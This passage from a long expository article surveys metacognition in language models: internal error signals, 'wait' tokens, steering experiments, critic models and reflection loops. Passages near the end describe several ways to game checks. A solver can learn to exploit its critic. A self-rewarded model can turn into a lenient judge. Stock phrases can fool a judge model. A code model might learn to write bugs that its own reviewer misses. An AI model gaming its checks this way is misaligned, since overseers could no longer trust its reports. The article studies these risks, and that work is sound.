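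The evidence for control is better. In an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe, Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but didn't name France. The researchers asked it either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. An early representation of France apparently helps later layers keep the word out of the answer, which is the kind of control that the wiring allows. But this representation encodes the word to avoid, and need not include any assessment of how well the model is avoiding it.

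## Feedback through the tokens a model writes

A single forward pass has no path from later layers back to early ones, but writing tokens provides one. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass and goes through every layer, so writing "wait" can lead the model to restart a calculation.

### How much a token can carry

The path is narrow. In the three-layer example, C1 is the final result at token 1, and it can reach the first layer at token 2 only by influencing which token comes next. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that choice carries at most

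$$\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}.$$

By comparison, one activation vector in Gemma 3 27B holds about 86,000 bits, at 16 bits per number. A token's usable capacity is lower than 17 bits, because a model can't use the same token to continue a sum and to express doubt, and because the choice of token is partly random unless the temperature is zero.

The model also keeps activations from earlier tokens in a *cache*, which later tokens read through attention. The cache carries far more information than the tokens do, but only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 1 at token 2 can't read anything that a higher layer computed at token 1. The confidence signal stored at the newline after an answer moved upward through the cache. A signal computed in a higher layer can reach the early layers only by changing the text the model writes.

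The limit on how much information one token can carry matters less over many tokens. A bare "wait" gives later forward passes little more than a cue to look again, but a 20-token sentence can carry up to 340 bits, enough to specify which step looks wrong and why.

### One error through the loop

Suppose a model solving a word problem writes "17 × 3 = 41". Correcting the error takes four steps:

1. Activations after "41" differ from those that would follow a correct product.
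2. The difference makes "Wait" more likely as the next token, and the program picks it.
3. "Wait" enters the next pass, and the model writes a new calculation instead of continuing from 41.
4. The new calculation gives 51.

Correction can fail at any of these steps. The activations may contain no trace of the error, or the trace may not affect the text. The model may write "Wait" and then carry on as before, or it may recalculate and get 41 again. Researchers can't tell from an uncorrected answer which step failed, so they have to test each one separately.

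### Signals that the text leaves out

A model's internal activations often indicate whether the solution it has written is correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on the activations at the last token of written solutions to 100 mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, the probes separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.96 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and 0.72 to 0.85 for four other models. The 3-billion-parameter model's own confidence ratings separated right from wrong much less well, with an AUROC of 0.67. They averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

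Yuan and colleagues argue that the model "knows" from its first step whether it will succeed. A probe on the activations at that step reached 0.79, while a simple classifier given only the step's words reached 0.59. But the classifier wasn't given the problem, so the probe's advantage may only reflect the problem's difficulty. The evidence is stronger for the complete solution. When the same model solved a problem on some attempts and failed on others, the probe usually gave the failed attempts higher error scores, though the difference was small in a model with 14 billion parameters.

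Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the reasoning by changing the error signal. Subtracting the error direction from the activations during a solution raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in the main test, and at full strength it lowered accuracy by 6 points in the smaller of two models. Mixing in equal parts of the activations from a correct solution reduced that model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but these experiments don't test whether it prompts a correction. An error signal doesn't need to contain the right answer, and removing it may only remove the warning. A better test would strengthen the signal and count how often the model goes back to an earlier step.

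Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-8B in *The Value Axis*. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant had to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and a user replied +1 or −1. They took the first paragraph the assistant wrote after finding the rule and subtracted the average activations before the required element from the average after it. This gave a direction intended to represent how well the current attempt is going.

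On competition mathematics problems, the model's activations fell sharply along this direction just before it backtracked. Steering them lower made the model backtrack more often, and steering them higher made it persist. The same steering also changed whether the model said its partial solution would succeed. This effect reversed when the question asked whether the solution would fail, so the vector wasn't simply promoting "yes".

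The direction therefore influences whether the model changes course, but it is an imperfect measure of success. Jiang and colleagues found higher values for correct code than for code with bugs, but the separation was stronger between the original code and working code whose variables they had renamed with single letters. Training a model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", raised the value of that word. When such models used their preferred words as names in a program, they wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered toward high value. A model could therefore become more confident for reasons unrelated to its progress.

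### Injected uncertainty

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested separately whether written confidence falls after an error and whether written doubt leads to a correction. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7B) made 15,200 attempts at grade-school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct.

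Theron analysed only problems that a model solved on 15% to 85% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the correct solution but not the ratings, identified the first wrong step in 2,017 attempts. In an earlier test on 100 faulty solutions with known errors, it located the error exactly in 85.

In the first phase, the models' ratings hardly responded to their errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the work so far ranged from 95.1% in Qwen to 99.9% in Phi-4. Llama's confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, compared with 4.1% of correct steps at the same depth. The other models' confidence dropped that much at fewer than 2% of their errors. Among steps with the same number, the ratings separated sound work from work that contained an error with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. Across all steps, the step number alone would have reached about 0.7, because every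 step after an error counts as off track.

The models' confidence ratings for the latest step and for the whole were also inconsistent. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being correct given the ones before it, the chance that all five are correct is only 77%. But the models' two ratings stayed close together, as if they were repeating a number instead of combining estimates.

In the second phase, Theron cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, changed both ratings to 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added a sentence beginning "Wait" that identified the step as wrong. Half of the prompts also included a rule to re-examine earlier steps if confidence in the work so far was below 50%. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. Only the third column comes from prompts with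 the rule.

| Model | Rating of 95% | Rating of 10% | Rating of 10%, with the rule | "Wait" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The texts in the first two columns differ only in the numbers, so the numbers must have caused the improvement. A rating of 50% had an intermediate effect. Changing only the numbers is an edit that can establish control in the token loop. But even when the text pointed to the faulty step, most continuations ended in a wrong answer.

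Low confidence ratings also did harm after correct steps. A rating of 10% instead of 95% lowered Llama's success rate from 82% to 69% and Phi-4's from 94% to 76%. With the rule in the prompt, Llama's rate fell from 76% to 53%. Llama then used words associated with backtracking in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from correct steps, so the low rating prompted checking regardless of whether the step was wrong.

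These costs determine how accurate a warning must be. If a fraction $\pi$ of warnings point to real errors, adding a low rating helps when

$$\pi \cdot \text{gain after errors} > (1-\pi) \cdot \text{loss after correct steps}.$$

Without the rule, a warning gains Llama 10.2 points after an error and loses it 13.0 after a correct step, so at least 56% of warnings must be right for them to help on balance. With the rule, the threshold is 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral. False alarms also accumulate over a solution. If each correct step has a 5% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one before an error at step six is 23%.

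Theron offers three possible explanations for the poor monitoring:

- Commitment: having written a step, a model tends to continue as if it were correct, until an outside token interrupts.
- Inability: the models can't tell whether the step is correct. Phi-4 is better at mathematics and monitored no better, which Theron counts against this. But the selection of problems weakens the comparison, because each model's ratings come from problems near the limit of its own ability.
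- Format: the models register the error internally but don't convert it into a percentage.

Yuan and colleagues' results give some support to the last explanation. Their probes reached 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models whose ratings Theron found nearly useless. However, the probes judged whole solutions to a wider range of problems, which is easier than finding a wrong step. Theron proposes asking each model to rate its own steps in a fresh prompt. If the ratings improved, that would suggest commitment was the cause of the poor ratings. If token probabilities fell at errors while the written percentages stayed high, the cause would more likely be the format.

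### Recovery from steering

Researchers can also cause the error themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated feature to their activations at every token. When steered with a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Another model scored Llama's first attempt 0 out of 100 and its second 75, although the steering continued throughout.

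Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model had to detect the change to its activations in order to restart. They took the opening text of steered responses and gave it to the same model without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in matched responses with steering. Its restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% with steering. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to cause a restart, and the steering made recovery harder. The model was monitoring its output, which didn't require privileged access to its activations.

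The recovery after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues compared the recovered text with new text written under the same steering. On a relevance scale, the recovered text scored 54.5, while new text scored 8.7 when it started from scratch and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of similar length. They interpret this to mean that on-topic context explains about half of the recovery, and that the rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal resistance to the steering. The comparison probably exaggerates the unexplained part, because they chose these episodes for their improved second attempts but didn't select the new text for success.

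Internal features contribute to restarts. Twenty-six features responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting these features to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while setting random features to zero did not reduce recovery. The 26 features may simply be part of how the model recognises off-topic text.

Making a model restart more often didn't make its restarts more successful. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop when it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. Similarly, training Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it write corrections more often without making it better at them.

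### Reports and habits

Models trained to reason at length often write such phrases. According to *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounted for 97% of the reflections that a keyword search found in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A model could write "wait" in response to an internal error signal, or out of a habit that training has attached to certain points in a solution, such as just after an answer. These explanations can overlap, since training could teach a model to write "wait" when an error signal is present.

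Much of this reflection leaves the answer unchanged. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes *rechecks*, which verify an earlier result, from *rethinks*, which revise the strategy. Rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflections, and the share was larger on easier problems. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections mostly confirm the existing answer and add little accuracy. Confirming an answer can still be sensible, but if "wait" usually precedes confirmation, the word alone is weak evidence that the model has detected an error.

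Changes of strategy are less common. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in over a million solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B changed strategy in 1.5% of solutions. It got 28% of those right, compared with 66% of the others.

A model may change strategy when it is already failing, so this doesn't mean that the change did harm. For a smaller Qwen model, comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the difference in accuracy from 18 percentage points to 8. That comparison still can't show what would have happened if the model had persisted from the same point. On crossword clues, solutions with a change were right more often, but the difference was no longer reliable when solutions to the same clue were compared.

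If changes of strategy express uncertainty, they should be more frequent when the model is more uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty as the average entropy over a whole solution. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with roughly double the odds of a change on crosswords, but 42% lower odds on mathematics problems. An average could miss a brief rise in uncertainty just before a change, so these results are only weak evidence against a monitoring signal.

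Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used steering to study what happens just before a model backtracks. They computed one steering vector from the activations of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked, and another from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model its developers had started from, on the same text. Adding the Llama vector made the distilled model backtrack but had no such effect on the original Llama. The vector didn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so Ward and colleagues suggest that reasoning training attached a new behaviour to an existing representation.

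It is unclear what that direction represents. It was active in many parts of the text and didn't reliably coincide with backtracking. Adding random noise also made "wait" more frequent, though by much less.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched 32,768 features of the same reasoning model for those that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait". In examples from one problem, steering individual features made the model start over, express uncertainty or check its conclusion. They then steered four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Solutions became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed near its original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

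These experiments show that activations influence backtracking, but this would also be true if backtracking were only a habit. To test for monitoring directly, researchers could plant errors in some solutions, leave otherwise identical ones correct, and count how often the model writes "wait" in each. The model should write "wait" more often after the planted errors if the word reports an error, and equally often in both cases if it is a habit tied to position. Researchers could then keep the text the same and copy only the suspected signal from one case to the other to test whether that signal produces the difference.

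Testing whether words like "wait" contribute to control requires changing them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) removes these words to prevent redundant loops of checking. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed checks contributed little to the answers. Monitoring can also appear in the text without leading to control. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes cases in which a model writes a well-founded verification step, doesn't use it and gives a wrong answer.

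### Loops that write no tokens

Some architectures remove the token bottleneck by feeding activations back directly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses two of them. Coconut uses the final activation vector from one pass as the next input, in place of a token. A looped transformer feeds its entire output back in and recomputes every position. In both, a late result can reach an early layer without first being converted into a token. A looped transformer could also revise its activations at an earlier token.

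Direct feedback can also reduce the number of steps. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions done at once, then two, then one. Xu and Sato prove that a model that writes its reasoning can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations, while a large enough latent model needs only as many steps as are proportional to the number of rounds. For an input of length $n$, about $(\log n)^k$ latent iterations can solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, a standard class of problems suited to parallel computation. The same number of written steps can't go beyond $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, which theorists generally assume is smaller. These results concern what a model could compute with suitable weights, not what it would learn.

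A model that reasons in writing can choose its tokens at random, so it can estimate quantities by repeated sampling, which a deterministic latent loop can't do. Such a loop also gives the same answer every time, so agreement across samples wouldn't measure confidence.

Latent reasoning models can change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice option a model favoured after each internal step. It counted a reversal if one option led for at least three steps in a row, and another later did the same and became the final answer. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the rest. In 72% of reversals, the model switched away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it switched to the correct answer.

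The paper calls this directed error correction. But the leading option could also change without any signal that the first choice was wrong, because evidence for another option builds up gradually, as in the postdecisional model of human confidence. An activation would be evidence of monitoring if it predicted the reversal while the first option was still clearly ahead, and if removing it prevented the reversal.

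## Critic models as an outside meta level

Researchers have to search for a meta level inside a model, but engineers can add one from outside by having a second model, called a *critic model*, check the first model's work. The critic fits easily into the two-level framework, though it is less clear how many errors it detects and whether the metacognition belongs to the first model or only to the system around it.

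### A verdict and a rule

A critic receives a task and a proposed answer. It returns a score such as 0.3, the location of an error such as "step 4", or a written criticism. A separate rule then accepts the answer, rejects it, selects the highest-scoring of several answers, or sends the work back to the solver with the criticism. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a critic that monitors a coding agent and scores how likely the run is to succeed. A low score can stop the run or trigger a retry.

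The critic does the monitoring, and a rule that acts on its verdict does the control. A critic whose verdict changes nothing only monitors, like the spy in Nelson and Narens's account. In code review, a person often decides how to act on the critic's comments, in place of a fixed rule. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by its Codex agent, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code.

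Most critic models take only text as input. A solver may write the same sentence whether it has learned a fact or is guessing, and a critic can't distinguish the two cases from that sentence alone, though a probe on the solver's activations might be able to.

### What a critic does to accuracy

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A critic rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so it accepts 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 86% are right. In general,

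$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,f},$$

where $s$ is the solver's accuracy, $a$ is the share of right answers the critic accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the solver's own accuracy the *verifier gain*, which is 26 points here. The cost is that the system withholds 44 answers, 12 of them right.

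Instead of withholding a rejected answer, the system can ask the solver to try again until the critic accepts one. If the solver has a 60% chance of being right on every question, this also gives 86% accuracy. But if the solver always gets the same 60 of 100 questions right and the other 40 wrong, the critic will eventually accept a wrong answer on each of the 40, provided its verdicts vary between attempts, and accuracy will fall back to 60%. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of solvers and critics and found that predicted gains correlated more strongly with actual gains when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three, though this correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains were the right size.

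### How developers train critics

An *outcome verifier* judges a finished answer. Each training example contains a question, a model's answer, and a label for whether the answer matches a reference solution. The verifier learns to predict the label.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Because expert labels are expensive, developers often generate labels automatically by having a model continue from a step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step's label is 0.75. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that these labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A false step can get a high label if the model writing the continuations tends to recover from it.

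This may be one reason why process reward models usually did worse than prompted language models in *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores on that test out of 100. Math-Shepherd-7B, trained on 445,000 automatically labelled examples, scored 31.5, and a later model trained on about 1.5 million examples scored 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was only prompted, scored 87.9.

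Critic models can learn to write critiques from examples, reinforcement learning, or both. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), early versions learned to write a critique and a verdict together, and researchers used the probability of the verdict token as the score.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a code-reviewing model, was an early critic trained by reinforcement learning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for, so they agreed more often on which critique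 was better, and the resulting critics performed better.

Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had produced the bugs itself. Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs, but also more nonexistent ones. The researchers therefore searched 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose one based on its reward score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. Changing the bonus makes the critic report problems more or less readily without retraining, much like moving Koriat and Goldsmith's report criterion.

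McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when the second person saw no critique. The difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

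CriticGPT's successor can read a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues want it to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If a caught bug saves $s$ minutes, checking a comment takes $v$, and a false alarm wastes a further $w$, the reviewer should comment when

$$p > \frac{v + w}{s + w},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct. With $s = 60$, $v = 5$ and $w = 10$, the threshold is about 0.21. In practice OpenAI tolerates some missed bugs in this reviewer, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. It reverses the priority for the automatic checks it uses in training code-writing models, where false alarms don't waste a developer's time.

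### Error detection and false alarms

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested critics on 888 university-level proofs written by models and marked by mathematicians. The first two columns of figures come from their results, and the last two are calculated from those rates. The third column is $d'$, which is $z(\text{share of valid proofs accepted}) - z(\text{share of invalid proofs accepted})$. The fourth applies the formula for accepted answers to each critic's rates, assuming a solver that is right 60% of the time.

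| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | $d'$ | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 1.4 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 1.3 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 1.5 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 1.5 | 70% |

Claude missed more than twice as many errors as GPT-5.5 but rejected far fewer valid proofs. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, the four critics distinguish valid from invalid proofs about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they accept a proof. GPT-5.5 was often too strict. In one analysis, it rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over matters such as conventional omissions or harmless notation.

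Critics can also reject an invalid proof for a bad reason. When Kong and colleagues required the critic's explanation to agree with the mathematicians', the share of invalid proofs counted as correctly rejected fell by an average of 12 percentage points. All these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers favoured proofs on which a smaller critic had given inconsistent verdicts.

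They also trained their own critic from a 35-billion-parameter model. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts raised its rejection of invalid proofs from 67% to 72%, with almost no change in its acceptance of valid ones. They then added more expert annotations and repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if all eight separate passes approved it. On 94 new proofs, the final system accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, compared with 63% and 80% for GPT-5.5.

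Weak critics tend to accept almost everything. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics on 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems. The weaker the critic, the closer the share of errors it caught came to zero and the share of correct steps it accepted came to 100%. For Llama-3.3-70B the two rates averaged 54%, barely better than guessing, so a stricter threshold alone would not have made it a good critic.

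On other tasks, models make the opposite error and reject valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. These programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested critics on financial statements. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 observable planted errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements, while four other models raised false alarms on 21% to 84% of the clean ones. Those four models had usually found real arithmetic differences that were not accounting errors.

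### Shared blind spots

If the earlier solver, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, is paired with a critic that shares many of its misconceptions, the critic might still accept 80% of right answers but reject only 30% of wrong ones. It would then accept 48 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so only 63% of the answers it accepts would be right. Half of the answers it rejects would also be right.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a model with 70 billion parameters checked its own solutions to 500 mathematics problems. It accepted all 385 correct solutions but also 100 of the 115 wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%. A version with 8 billion parameters improved from 59% to 79% because it caught about two-thirds of its errors.

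A critic model may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, even when the two are different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, as did models from the same company. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be especially tempting, and if the answer key is wrong, models that choose the correct answer are counted as sharing an error.

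Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared errors as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

*HALLMARK* (2026) gives a way to estimate how much a second critic helps. Two models checked 1,119 citations. Both were right on 620, both were wrong on 274, and they disagreed on 225. If their errors had been independent, with the same average accuracy, both would have been wrong on at most about 134. Having a person check every disagreement would still leave 274 wrong verdicts among the 894 citations on which the models agreed.

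Asking the same critic repeatedly adds even less independent information. Kong and colleagues' critic accepted 81% of valid proofs in a single pass, and 79% when they required eight passes to approve. If the passes had been independent, all eight would have approved only about 19%, so they nearly always agreed on valid proofs. Requiring eight approvals caught some additional errors, but far fewer than eight independent critics would have.

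Critics may also favour work that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the critic came from a different model family. The more similar the solver's and critic's solutions were, the more often the critic accepted wrong answers.

This need not mean that a critic recognises and prefers its own work. A strong solver leaves little room for improvement, and its remaining errors may be hard for any critic to find. Some solvers also check their work while writing it. Words such as "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 1–2% of those from older model families, so Qwen3's remaining errors may be ones that its own checks missed.

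In Pandit and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Stronger evidence is that Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's.

### Solver and critic in one model

Developers can also train one model both to solve problems and to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program marks them against a reference answer. The model then reads the problem and one of these solutions, judges whether the solution is correct, and earns a reward if its verdict matches the program's.

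*$V_1$* (2026) trains a model to compare pairs of its own solutions and score each one. Only scores near the ends of the scale can earn a reward, so the model gains nothing from middling scores. Each pair must also include at least one correct solution, because a model could otherwise, in principle, earn rewards by writing obviously wrong solutions and scoring them low. The training also made the model's first answers more accurate when no checking followed, so practice at checking can improve a model's solutions even without a critic.

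Both methods rely on outside grading. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model rewarded by its own verdicts can earn more either by solving problems better or by becoming a more lenient critic, so its measured reward can rise while its real performance falls. Keeping the critic fixed prevents this, but the solver can still learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average rate at which Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers to 81%.

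This kind of exploitation also weakens the asymmetry between the levels. In Nelson and Narens's framework, the object level has no model of the meta level, but a solver trained against a critic can learn what that critic accepts.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it might learn to evade its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how often authors act on the reviewer's comments, which is 46% of the time for code written by Codex and 53% for code written by people. They interpret these rates as similar effectiveness. But a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so the rates could be similar even if the model had learned to write bugs that it misses in review.

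### The model or the system

A system made up of a solver, a critic and a rule can monitor and control the solver's work, so it can have a meta level without giving the solver one. If an engineer replaces the critic with another company's model, the system's monitoring changes but the solver stays the same. Liu and colleagues count both abilities trained into a model and modules added to a system as metacognition. This is reasonable for a survey, but it doesn't specify which of the two an experiment has found.

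Even a critic that shares weights with the model that wrote the answer may judge that answer as it would anyone else's if it receives it in a fresh prompt. Lu and colleagues tested critics in roughly this way, with a prompt that presented every answer as a student's. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can use information from the process that produced its answer.

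*FABSVer* (2026) notes that some developers ask a model for its verdict on an answer in a separate prompt, while others ask later in the same conversation. In the same conversation, the model can attend to activations from when it wrote the answer, including any confidence signal stored there. This gives a stronger reason to count the meta level as part of the model. To test this, researchers could ask the model to judge the same answers both ways and give the full conversation to an equally skilled outside critic. If the model judged its answers better than the critic did, but lost that advantage in a separate prompt, its verdicts in the original conversation would probably depend on more than the text.

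## Reflection loops built from several calls

A program can use one model as both solver and critic by calling it several times. Such a reflection loop usually has five steps:

1. Answer: the model answers the question.
2. Assess: the program copies the answer into a new prompt, and the model criticises or rates it.
3. Decide: the program compares the rating with a threshold, or checks whether the criticism found a problem. Some programs leave this step to the model by asking it whether to keep the answer.
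4. Retry or stop: if the decision is to retry, the program chooses which earlier material to show the model, and the model answers again. A limit on the number of rounds ends the loop.
5. Select: if there are several answers, the program returns the last one, takes a vote, or asks the model to choose.

In a reflection loop, the model does the monitoring, while the program that calls it does much or all of the control. The loop can raise accuracy even if the model has no self-knowledge, because it also gives the model more attempts and sometimes a better prompt or outside information.

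### Early loops and correct labels

Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, set the pattern for reflection loops. In Self-Refine, a program repeatedly prompts a model to criticise its answer and revise it. In Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong after feedback on a task, and the program stores the note for the next trial. The papers introducing both methods reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined how much of such gains came from the models' own judgment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

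Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of loop for up to two rounds, first using the correct answers to decide when to stop and then letting the model decide.

| Model and test | First answer | Correct answer decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
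| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the program stops revising once an answer is correct, accuracy can't fall, and even guessing raises it. The common-sense questions have five options each. Replacing each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of them and raise accuracy to 87.9%, and GPT-3.5 itself did barely better.

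When asked to judge its own mathematics answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of them and changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On the common-sense questions, many wrong options look plausible, and asking the model to find problems may push it toward one of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also attributes the difficulty to monitoring, since the models tested could correct an error once someone told them where it was.

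Self-Refine's gains had a different weakness in one task, which was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, the loop raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% in its first answer, and the loop lowered this to 75.1%.

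A fair test must also account for the extra calls. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the grade-school problems by criticising one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### Self-correction in newer models

Later results are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics and causal reasoning. Asking the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

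The result depends on the model's initial accuracy $A$, the share $r$ of wrong answers it corrects, and the share $h$ of right answers it spoils:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\,r - A\,h.$$

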